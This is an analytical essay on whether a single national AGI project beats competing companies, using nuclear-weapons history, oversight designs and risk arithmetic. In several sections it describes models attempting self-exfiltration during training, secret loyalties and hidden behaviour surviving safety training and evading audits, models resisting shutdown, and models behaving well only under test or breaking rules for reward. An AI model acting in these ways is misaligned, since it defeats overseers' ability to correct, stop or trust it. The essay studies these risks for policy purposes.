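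Big public projects can be open. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Lilian Coral prefers the Human Genome Project as a precedent and thinks the nuclear precedent is counterproductive. The genome project is a good model for sharing benefits, since it published its data. But its leaders had much less reason for secrecy than the leaders of an AGI project would, because a genome sequence could not be used to overpower a country.

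The comparison with weapons programs is weaker for the technology itself. By 1942 physicists understood the bomb well enough to divide the work into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that many teams could do at once. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that a project begun in 1932 probably could not have produced a bomb by 1935, however much money it had. They thought AGI had not yet reached the 1942 stage. Developers have since become very good at making models more capable, but they still train a model first and find out afterwards what it can do. Weapons engineers could list the ways a bomb might go off by accident and test each one, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI might misbehave, some of which could involve the AI hiding what it is doing.

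Funding is another difference, and it favors a single project. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US output. Levin and Maas put that at around $80 billion a year in 2020 terms and considered it effectively beyond private companies. Microsoft alone planned to spend that much on infrastructure in 2025. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that private spending on this scale makes the present race unlike the Manhattan Project, and cites a colleague's point that canceling the bomb would not have crashed the stock market. A taxpayer-funded project would face less pressure from investors to continue. But to create one, the government would have to take over or shut out companies that investors had already put huge sums into.

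Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear analogy that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from seeing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That argument works for choosing policies, but the analogy can help predict how an AGI project's managers would behave only if the project shares whatever caused managers' behavior in weapons programs. Deadlines, secrecy and self-policing are features of organizations rather than technologies, so the analogy is stronger for this purpose than its critics suggest.

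### Would the builders be more careful with AI?

An AGI project could be safer than the weapons programs because its managers would have a selfish reason for caution that the managers at Hanford lacked. The Hanford site could produce plutonium even if its waste poisoned people nearby. An AGI project that lost control of its AI would fail at its own purpose, and its managers would be among the victims.

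There is some historical support for this. The builders of the atomic bomb took seriously the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including them, and they calculated whether it could happen.

But weapons programs also had accidents that set back their own work. Because of the Windscale fire, Britain lost both of the reactors there that made material for its bombs. The 1969 fire at Rocky Flats interrupted American production of bomb parts, and a reactor leak crippled K-19, the Soviet navy's first nuclear-powered missile submarine. When Louis Slotin died, Los Alamos lost an expert and paused his line of experiments. These programs' managers wanted to avoid such losses. They failed because they misjudged the danger, or because the precautions took time they did not think they had.

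Self-interest makes people cautious only if they recognize the risk. The physicists could calculate whether a fire in the atmosphere would spread, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a model will stay under control, so a director under pressure could sincerely believe it was safe. Even a director who understood the risk might accept it if a rival's victory seemed as bad as losing control of the model, as the teams do in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues.

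The weapons programs could also recover from their failures. Los Alamos changed its methods after two deaths, and Hanford cut its emissions after the war. An AGI project could also learn from small failures, but it probably couldn't recover from an AI takeover.

These differences also mean that we cannot estimate the probability of an AI disaster by dividing the number of nuclear disasters by the number of weapons programs. The nuclear accidents were leaks, fires and chain reactions at many sites over decades, and none resembles a system that resists its operators. The accident record does support a warning that officials tend to put deadlines ahead of safety when they are responsible for both and outsiders cannot see what they are doing, unless someone independent can stop the work. It doesn't show how often this would happen in an AGI project, or whether competing companies would do worse.

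### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Supporters of a national project usually justify it by the need to beat a rival. The Manhattan Project offers evidence of what happens when that rival drops out.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter Germany from using one. He later said he had seen from the beginning that this didn't really justify his being there, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut (Underwood 2009, in *Joseph Rotblat*). In March 1944, according to his *Rotblat Account*, he heard General Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

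Security officers responded by producing a thick file and accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily disproved the accusation, and the head of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless. Even so, before he sailed on Christmas Eve, Rotblat had to promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he agreed to pretend that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

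Hardly anyone followed Joseph Rotblat in leaving the Manhattan Project. CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, although Germany was near defeat and Japan was widely known to lack the resources to make a bomb. Rotblat said that the most common reason colleagues gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

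The motives that sustained the atomic bomb project could also keep an AGI project going. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds the bomb builders' reasons eerily similar to those of AI developers. In 1940, two physicists in Britain warned that the bomb might be unsuitable for the country to use because it would kill so many civilians, but thought Britain needed one in case Germany was building it. Fear of a rival started the work, but curiosity, career ambitions and the hope of ending the war remained after that fear had gone.

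### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, tried to influence the project from inside. On July 17, 1945, the day after the Trinity test, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They wrote that Germany's defeat had "averted" the danger of an atomic attack on America. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, but they did not ask him to end the project. They also warned that rival powers with such weapons would put all cities in danger of "sudden annihilation".

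Truman never saw Szilard's petition. It went from Szilard to Arthur Compton, then to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. The Nuclear Museum says that an assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as "Secret". Officials also compiled lists that marked signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation. That is plausible, though the lists alone don't prove it.

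Nobody can know whether objections to using the bomb would have changed Truman's mind. But the official in charge of building it also controlled whether those objections reached the president, and secrecy kept the signers from appealing to the public.

### Do projects stop when the rival does?

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but it sped up after Germany surrendered. Its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, testified in 1954 that his laboratory had never worked harder to save time than between the surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima. The continuing war with Japan may explain this urgency, but the episode still shows how easily a project's purpose can change.

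The United States also kept building up its missile force after learning that it was ahead. In 1961 US intelligence found that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. South Africa is an exception. It dismantled its six nuclear bombs after the Cold War wound down and Cuban troops began leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them, although its white government may also have wanted to keep the bombs from its successors.

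A weapons project can end when the threat that justified it disappears, but its supporters shouldn't assume that it will. An AGI project would have more reasons to continue than a bomb project, because AI has so many peaceful uses. If China stopped pursuing AGI, American officials could still want the medicines, economic growth or military advantage that AGI could bring.

Open dissent is easier in the AI industry of 2026 than it was at Los Alamos. The researcher Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety. Philbrick (2026), in *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic in September and immediately wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. If a country had only one AGI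 project, a researcher who lost faith in it could not move to a competitor there and might, like Rotblat, have to keep the reason for leaving secret.

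## Can rules and oversight stop a national project from being seized?

If a country has only one AGI project, any check on dangerous work or abuse of power has to come from within the project or from the government. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes one of the most detailed designs for such checks. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralize. She also doesn't address concentrated power, so most of her seven features guard against accidents and misuse, and the main defenses against a coup have to come from other proposals.

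### Seven safety features

The first feature is a reporting system in which technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (perhaps every quarter), whenever effective computing grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy in 2025 called for tests at every doubling of effective computing, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective computing grew 64-fold, these policies would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

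Urgent warnings would travel over a system like CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Staff with less urgent worries could use a dissent channel. Some agencies' channels only ensure that leaders hear a complaint, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants one that must resolve it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the case, and the employee can appeal. A surrogate can argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. Leo Szilard had no such channel for his 1945 petition.

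Whistleblower law would also need to change. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

The second feature is a set of rules for pausing. The project would decide in advance which abilities require a halt, and set a much lower threshold for reporting an ability. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by telling a designated contact, who would never interact with the model, so it could not persuade them. Toyota similarly lets anyone on the production line stop it by pulling a cord. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

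The project would also stop at four checkpoints:

- before training begins;
- after the first, broadest stage of training;
- before anyone in the project uses the model;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each one, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a conclusive case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so she expects the rules to cause real delays.

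The third feature is a board of civilian experts that would judge the safety cases. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created for the nuclear weapons plants in 1988. It has up to five members, no more than three from the same party, and the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Her board, unlike that one, would have binding authority under an act of Congress, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over civilian reactors.

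She would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, to avoid concentrating power in it. But a model that did exactly what the president asked could then pass every checkpoint, even if he asked it to help him stay in office illegally.

The other four features support these decisions:

- **Audit and risk monitoring.** A special inspector general or similar team would check whether the safety methods worked. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and have no part in deciding what to do about it.
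- **A geopolitics division.** Its analysts would track China's progress. They would work apart from the developers, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. They would also plan for a pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen weights and a coup by people inside the project.
- **A verification project.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with a treaty on AI, perhaps together with other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods of verifying a nuclear treaty in 1988, while they were still rivals.
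- **A plan for automated research.** The board would limit how much authority AI researchers had and how much they could speed up the work. If they made progress 30 times as fast, a review that had needed 20 people might need 600.

### A project that only trains and tests

A government could also limit a project by giving it less to do. Forethought describes a hybrid design in which private companies adapt and sell the project's models, which is meant to minimize the project's power. In one version, the project could do training beyond the first stage only if that stage or the safety tests required it, and more than five companies would compete to sell access. Only the project could increase the computing used in the first stage, so the companies would not race each other to build larger models. Because the project would sell nothing to the public, it could not charge monopoly prices or spend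 its profits on lobbying.

For a project with wider duties, Forethought suggests restricting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

These limits restrict what the project is allowed to do, but it would be able to do much more. It would still get every new model first. If it used AI researchers to build the next model, it would have a workforce that could adapt a model for purposes the rules forbade. A secret loyalty instilled in the first stage might survive the companies' later training, as hidden behavior survived safety training in the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. But people at several companies would be working closely with the same model, and they might notice something the project's staff had missed or hidden.

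### Remedies for coups

One safeguard against an AI-enabled coup is to publish the rules the AI must follow, including whose orders it must obey and which it must refuse. If the rules forbid it to help anyone defy an election result, legislators and judges can test whether it complies. Published rules do little against hidden loyalties, however. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny may be able to address loyalties written openly into a model's rules, but that secret ones require technical solutions.

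Audits are one possible safeguard, but they are not yet reliable. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected that it was secretly loyal to someone, even with a hint about whom. Examining the training data worked better. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict controls on who can alter the training process, with no exception for executives. It also advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get testing tools from someone other than the developer. A country with a single project could not buy from several vendors and might struggle to find independent testing tools.

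Another remedy is to give Congress, the courts and inspectors access to AI as strong as the president's. They could use it to check the project's safety case for weaknesses or an agency's accounts for signs of fraud.

The project could also log every instruction to its strongest models and every change to their training, and store copies with several branches of government. A director who asked a model to plan the arrest of opposition leaders would leave a record that he could not erase alone. The logs would be too long for people to read in full, so they would need AI to search them. If that AI came from the same project, it might share a hidden loyalty with the project's other models and skip the incriminating entries.

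### When the president wants to go ahead

Suppose an engineer on the night shift sees the project's largest model trying to copy itself to an outside computer during training. She tells the designated contact, who stops the run. Within an hour, she sends a report to the audit and risk-monitoring teams, who find it credible. By morning, the board and a senior official also know, and an emergency message has reached the president.

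The president wants to continue the run because his advisers think China is two months behind. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, he can order a halt but not a restart. If four of the board's five members have to approve a restart and only three do, the run stays off.

Everyone has followed the rules so far, but the president might be able to fire the two members who voted no. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop a president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies in the same way.

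The ruling might not cover an AGI board, because the Court was discussing agencies that act against private parties, and this board would mainly restrain a government project. But the Court also reasoned that all power in the executive branch belongs to the president. It upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new board would not have.

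With the two opponents gone, the board supports the restart by three votes to none. The run can resume if the law counts only sitting members, but if it requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the president gains nothing until the Senate confirms a replacement. The Congressional Research Service lists requirements for minimum attendance, supermajorities and Senate confirmation among the tools Congress probably still has. A voting rule like this could therefore protect the board better than a ban on firing its members.

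A president can also weaken a board by leaving seats empty. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that the nuclear board Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model had only two members from January 2025, too few for a quorum, and one from that October. A board without a quorum can't object to a project, but it also can't give any approval the project needs. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints require such approval, so the project couldn't pass them. Her rules for emergency pauses are less clear, because she requires senior approval both to prolong a pause and to end one. Congress would have to specify that training stays paused if the board cannot vote.

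An oversight board also has to know what is happening. The law requires the Department of Energy to give the nuclear safety board access to the department's facilities. But in summer 2026 the board's chair told Congress that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the nuclear site in Nevada.

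Finally, the president could ignore the board and order the project's director to restart. Oversight is most likely to fail at this step. The engineer could go to an inspector general, but presidents can dismiss those too, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. If she told a newspaper, she might go to prison for revealing secrets. A court could order a halt, but only if someone with the right to sue learned of the restart, and the training might be over before the judge ruled.

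The data center has no outside connection, so the president cannot restart the run without a technician. The technicians' refusal would therefore be the last check, and there will be fewer technicians as the project automates more of their work.

### Paper rules and physical checks

The main objection to relying on safeguards is that they bind a project only while its leaders accept them. Forethought calls them "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Competition constrains a company even without its leaders' consent, because rivals will try to expose its failures and win its customers.

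That is an advantage, but competition between AI companies also depends on policy, since a government willing to defy its own safety board might also be willing to take over the companies. Doing so would mean acting openly against several organizations with their own money, lawyers and advanced AI, which is much harder than firing two board members. Competition is therefore the stronger check, though it could still fail.

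Supporters of a single project can reply that the government should set up the checks before the project is powerful enough to ignore them. A new project depends on thousands of employees, chip suppliers and money from Congress, which could refuse to fund it until the board and the shared logs were in place. But leaders may see little need for checks at that stage, and a project started in a crisis may not have them.

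Early checks can also be built into hardware. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that work only with a valid license, an idea meant mainly for export controls and treaties. Congress could use such chips domestically by giving the board one of the keys needed to license a large training run. The president could still fire the board's members, but the run could not start without the board's key. The chips may take several years to develop, and engineers with enough time could probably bypass or replace them. Doing so would delay the run and involve more people who might refuse to help or tell others.

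Requiring more keys gives more protection only if the keyholders are independent. Suppose a run needs three keys and each holder has a 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three give in is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the president chose all three for their loyalty, it could be 20% or much more. Requiring more keys also blocks more safe runs. If each holder has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a safe run, three holders will block about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³).

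In Forethought's note on an international project, MacAskill expects coalition members to insist on checks such as kill switches and divided model weights, because each fears that the others will disempower it. In a national project, the opposition party has the most similar motive, but it may not have enough votes in Congress to require these checks when the project begins.

### Accidents against coups

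Some safeguards reduce the risk of both accidents and coups, while others reduce one risk at the expense of the other.

| Safeguard | Risk of accidents and misuse | Risk of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval at each checkpoint | Lower | Lower, if no one person controls the board |
| Logs that several branches can read | Lower | Lower |
| Limits on automated research | Lower | Lower, because more people stay involved |
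| Any employee can halt training | Lower | Little change once the model is finished |
| Emergency warnings to the president | Lower | Higher, if nobody outside the executive branch gets them |
| Strong AI for Congress and the courts | Higher, because more people could leak or misuse it | Lower |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Possibly higher | Lower |

Giving employees the power to halt training also creates a smaller risk that a foreign spy could use it to delay the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk because a dangerous model might leave no time for a review, and because a pause longer than an hour would need senior approval.

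Emergency warnings are a problem because a president who is warned that a model can break into military networks also learns that he has such a model. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous abilities to the board, selected executive branch officials, and the audit and risk teams. Sending them to congressional leaders of both parties at the same time would keep the president from learning first, but a few more people might leak the secret.

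Refusals are harder to reconcile with developers' need to correct a faulty model or switch it off. A model trained to resist illegitimate orders might mistake a correction for a coup, or use the possibility of a coup as an excuse to disobey. Developers could instead train it to decline an illegal order openly but never to deceive its operators or resist a shutdown. A plotter could then shut it down and retrain it until it complied, so this compromise protects against a coup only if nobody acting alone can retrain the model.

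## How does the case for one project change with the definition of catastrophe?

Some safeguards for a national project make accidents less likely but coups more likely, or the reverse. Creating the project may involve a similar trade-off on a larger scale. In Forethought's research note, Hadshar and Davidson call these trade-offs "really hard" and say they haven't modeled them. Even a rough calculation can help separate what depends on forecasts from what depends on values.

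### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that if several American companies keep competing, there is a 10% chance of AI takeover and a 3% chance of permanent rule by a few people. A single national project would be less hurried, which lowers the risk of takeover to 7%. But it would give fewer people control of the strongest AI, which raises the risk of permanent rule to 8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

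Someone who uses the race-focused definition supports the project, because its risk is 7% and the companies' is 10%. The concentration-focused definition counts both outcomes. If they are equally bad, the project is the worse option, because its total risk is 15% and the companies' is 13%.

They may not be equally bad, though. Let *f* be the loss from permanent rule as a fraction of the loss from extinction, and assume for now that an AI takeover ends in extinction. The expected loss is then 10 + 3*f* with several companies and 7 + 8*f* with one project. The project is better if

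7 + 8*f* < 10 + 3*f*, which simplifies to *f* < 0.6.

The threshold of 0.6 is the three-percentage-point fall in the risk of takeover divided by the five-point rise in the risk of permanent rule.

Suppose that China speeds up in response and the project hurries to stay ahead, so that the risk of takeover rises to 11%. Both risks are then higher with the project, which makes it the worse option under either definition, whatever *f* is. If China's response is milder and the risk of takeover falls, but only to 9%, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

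The result also depends on the initial risk of AI takeover. Suppose the project removes 30% of that risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the project cuts it to 35%, and the threshold is 3, so the project is the better choice unless permanent rule is more than three times as bad as extinction. If the risk starts at 5%, the threshold is only 0.3.

### When the alternative is another dictatorship

The 3% leaves out the danger, emphasized by supporters of a national project, that a private company or China might gain a decisive advantage and keep power permanently. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. They note that an automated army would be an especially attractive target for foreign hackers, who could take control of its weapons instead of just disabling them.

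Suppose the chance of permanent private or Chinese rule is 9% with several companies and 1% with a national project. The total risk of permanent rule is then 12% with several companies and 9% with the project.

| Assumptions | Several companies: takeover, permanent rule | One project: takeover, permanent rule | Better under the race-focused definition | Better under the concentration-focused definition |
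|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10%, 3% | 7%, 8% | One project | One project if *f* is below 0.6 |
| China speeds up | 10%, 3% | 11%, 8% | Several companies | Several companies |
| A company or China might rule | 10%, 12% | 7%, 9% | One project | One project |
| A company or China might rule, and China speeds up | 10%, 12% | 11%, 9% | Several companies | One project if *f* is above 1/3 |

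The last row reverses the usual positions. People who worry about concentrated power have a reason to centralize, and people who count only extinction and loss of control have a reason not to. This reversal is more plausible if the feared ruler is an American company than if it is China. If China sped up enough to raise the risk of takeover, the project would probably not cut China's chance of winning by much.

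The calculation also treats the two risks as separate, but making AI safer can increase the danger from the people who control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may be evidence for catastrophic misuse. Their *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the underlying dilemma, in which a misaligned AGI might disempower everyone, while an aligned one would give its owners more power than anyone could plausibly be trusted with. In the original example, the project prevents an AI takeover in three cases out of 100, and in each of them someone ends up in control of a working AGI. If one of those three cases led to permanent rule, preventing takeovers would account for one of the five percentage points by which the risk of permanent rule rises.

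### How bad is permanent rule compared with extinction?

Arthur Compton's remark that he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind is the usual example of treating extinction as incomparably worse than tyranny. The novelist Pearl Buck published the remark in a Sunday magazine in 1959, along with his supposed limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere.

Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of her quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe said igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible", so there had never been even a three-in-a-million chance of it.

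Taken literally, Compton's rule implies a tiny *f*. Suppose that giving up the bomb would have meant a 10% chance of Nazi victory. At his limit, the two expected losses are equal, so 0.000003 = 0.1 × *f*, and *f* is 0.00003. Extinction would then be about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. Few people would accept that figure for a tyranny that never ended, and Compton may have assumed that Nazi rule would end eventually. Katzke and Futerman quote his remark but call it an extreme position, and their case against racing does not depend on it.

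The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote in their warning about an AI race, expresses the opposite view. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that cares only about national survival. For that government, Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control of AI, so *f* is 1. But this counts only the government's own loss. Most of the world's people are neither American nor Chinese, and many might much prefer life under a foreign power to death.

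A common argument for a low *f* is that a dictatorship, unlike extinction, can end. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, notes that most totalitarian regimes so far have survived for only a few decades. This is a reason to doubt that a new regime would be permanent, but not a reason to think permanent rule would be tolerable. A rough estimate of *f* that separates these two points is the chance that the regime lasts multiplied by the share of the future's value it would destroy if it did. If the regime has a 50% chance of lasting and would destroy 90% of that value, *f* is 0.45, which is low enough to favor the project in the original example. If the chance of lasting is 80%, *f* is 0.72, which is too high. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that AI systems do not die, which could make a regime more likely to last.

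The share of value that a regime destroys, *f*, could be almost any size. A small group that ruled permanently but left people mostly free might destroy a tenth of it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that lock-in can lower the future's value by varying amounts, and that preventing less drastic losses might be worth more than preventing existential catastrophes. It also describes a future of almost no value in which a superintelligence keeps humanity alive much as people conserve giant pandas. If a regime tortured billions of people, the future could be worse than one with nobody in it, in which case *f* would be above 1.

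People who care only about those alive today have a different reason to choose a low *f*. Extinction would kill everyone, and most people would probably rather live under a dictator than die. Someone with this view also cares much less whether the regime lasts a century or a million years.

### Davidson's case against human rulers

An AI takeover might not end in extinction, and some people think it could be less bad than rule by a person. Tom Davidson leans towards this view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

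Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people can still benefit from both. AI developers reward their models for seeming kind and honest, and can monitor a model's behavior, and even its thinking, much more closely than society can monitor a person's. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

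However, whoever took over the world would not be a random person or AI. An AI that took over would have had training that went badly wrong. Davidson replies that developers try to give a model both good values and an unwillingness to seize power. A takeover would show that they had failed to make it unwilling to seize power, but would be only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. A person who took over would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson concedes that a dictator whose position was completely secure would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

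Davidson's argument relies heavily on the good behavior of the models he knew, which is weak evidence about a model capable of taking over. Such a model might well behave kindly during tests because it knows what its developers want to see. Davidson also warns that developers may train future models mostly on tasks that computers grade automatically, which would reward productivity rather than kindness. Models trained that way might use the future for something people would consider almost worthless. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards.

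Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong raised further objections. One pointed out that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and that many such goals would lead to human extinction, which hardly any competent person wants. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test that last claim, since even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and that a dictator who could replace people with AI might kill nearly everyone. A third thought Davidson's own arguments still made human takeover look better on average.

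Davidson's view would weaken the case for a project even if he is only partly right. Let *g* be the loss from an AI takeover as a fraction of the loss from extinction. With the original numbers, the project is better if *f*/*g* is below 0.6. Suppose *f* is 0.5. If every takeover ends in extinction, *g* is 1, the ratio is 0.5, and the project is better. If *g* is 0.8, the ratio is 0.625 and the project is slightly worse.

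### Seven ways an American project could fail

Barnett and Scher list seven ways a US national project could fail, roughly in the order it would face them. The examples in the table are theirs, while the last two columns apply the two definitions of catastrophe.

| Failure | Example | Catastrophe under the race-focused definition? | Catastrophe under the concentration-focused definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
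| Too small a lead | China overtakes the United States | Not by itself | Only if China then imposes lasting, unaccountable rule |
| Spread of dangerous abilities | Terrorists use AI to make biological weapons | Only if it leads to extinction | Only if it leads to extinction |
| War | The threat of an intelligence explosion leads to war with China | Only if it leads to extinction | Only if it leads to extinction or lasting rule by a few |
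| Technical limits | Progress requires more computing power than the United States has | No | No |
| Misalignment | Developers rush and lose control of the AI | Yes | Yes |
| No decisive advantage | Superintelligence cannot overcome nuclear deterrence | No | No |
| Failure of governance | Someone uses AI to seize power | No | Yes, if the seizure lasts |

The race-focused definition counts only misalignment, so a person who relies on it can ignore much of what Barnett and Scher fear. The chance that the project fails is also different from the chance of a catastrophe. If the project ran out of computing power, for instance, taxpayers would lose a great deal of money, but this would not be a catastrophe.

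The last two failures in the table are hard to avoid together. In Barnett and Scher's scenario, the project needs a decisive advantage to establish American control over AI worldwide, but the same advantage would make a seizure of power very hard to reverse. They also count it as a failure of governance if leaders decline to use superintelligence for fear of abuses of power, though under the concentration-focused definition that restraint might be the leaders' best choice.

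### What the main authors conclude

| | Harms they want to avoid | Forecast that matters most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar and Davidson | AI takeover, spread of dangerous technology, concentrated power | China would speed up, and regulation could limit racing among Western companies | One Western project is probably bad on balance, but this is very uncertain |
| MacAskill | AI takeover, world dictatorship | A coalition of democracies would insist on checks | Tentatively for an international project |
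| Katzke and Futerman | War, loss of control, the end of American democracy | A race to a decisive weapon would provoke rivals | Against racing, for a verified agreement |
| Barnett and Scher | Loss of control, misuse, war, authoritarian lock-in | Developers will not learn to control superintelligence in time | Against a US project, for a worldwide halt |

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single project mainly because it would concentrate power, but their verdict doesn't require them to think that dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction. They also expect that centralizing would not significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. If that risk stays at 10% while the risk of permanent rule rises, a single project is the worse option for any *f* above zero.

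They list seven ways they could be wrong, and six are about what would happen or what is possible. For example, it might be impossible to secure several companies against theft, or there might be a reliable way to prevent coups inside one project. The seventh is that the risk of AI takeover or world-ending technology might outweigh the risk of concentrated power, which depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. They also observe that a well-run project and well-regulated companies both require a competent US government, so comparing a good version of one with a bad version of the other is unfair.

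MacAskill compares an international project with a purely American one, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations. He tentatively considers the international project the most desirable of the feasible options. It would limit any one country's power more than an American project would. Compared with private companies, it could reduce racing but concentrate power.

Part of MacAskill's case is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a coalition is safer than a single country. Suppose each of his nine founding countries has an independent 10% chance of having a leader who wants to be a dictator. The chance that at least five of them do is about 0.09%, compared with 10% for a single country. The coalition would give much less protection than this, because leaders with similar ambitions often rise at the same time and because the United States could make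 most decisions by itself under his plan.

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy as three successive barriers that a country would have to get past to "win" a race. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one (an invented figure), its chance of getting past all three would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Because the risks compound in this way, they can oppose racing without estimating how likely developers are to lose control. Their argument is against racing to superintelligence, not against centralization as such, so it also applies to a government that urges several companies to race.

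Barnett and Scher think AI is dangerous enough that the choice between one project and several is a choice between unacceptable options. Only a halt gets a low rating from them for the risk of losing control. A halt has to be achievable, though. Suppose a successful one would lower the risk of takeover to 2%, while a failed attempt would leave the companies racing at 10%. If *h* is the chance of success, the attempt is safer than a project with a 7% risk when

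2*h* + 10(1 − *h*) < 7, which simplifies to *h* > 0.375.

Barnett and Scher would reject the 7%, because they don't believe a rushed national project would be much safer than rushed companies. If the project's risk were also 10%, any chance of a successful halt would be worth taking, as long as a failed attempt did no harm.

A halt could also concentrate power. Barnett and Scher rate its risk of harmful lock-in as medium and warn that central control of computing power could lead to authoritarian rule. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about monitoring and enforcement against other global risks. Anyone who defines catastrophe in terms of concentrated power therefore has to ask who would run the inspections and who could remove those people.

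### Values and forecasts

Everyone cited in the table wants to avoid both AI takeover and permanent dictatorship, and they disagree mostly about forecasts. Hadshar and Davidson are far less worried about misalignment than Barnett and Scher, who consider loss of control the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. MacAskill would start the project without China if necessary, whereas Katzke and Futerman think a project that threatened China's survival could provoke an attack. Better evidence about alignment and Chinese intentions could narrow these disagreements.

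The number *f* depends partly on forecasts of how long a regime would last and how its rulers would behave, and partly on values, including how much an unfree life is worth and how much weight to give people not yet born. Two people could agree on every probability in the original example and still disagree about the project because one thinks *f* is 0.3 and the other 0.9. If the project would raise the risk of takeover to 11%, as in the second row of the first table, they would both oppose it.

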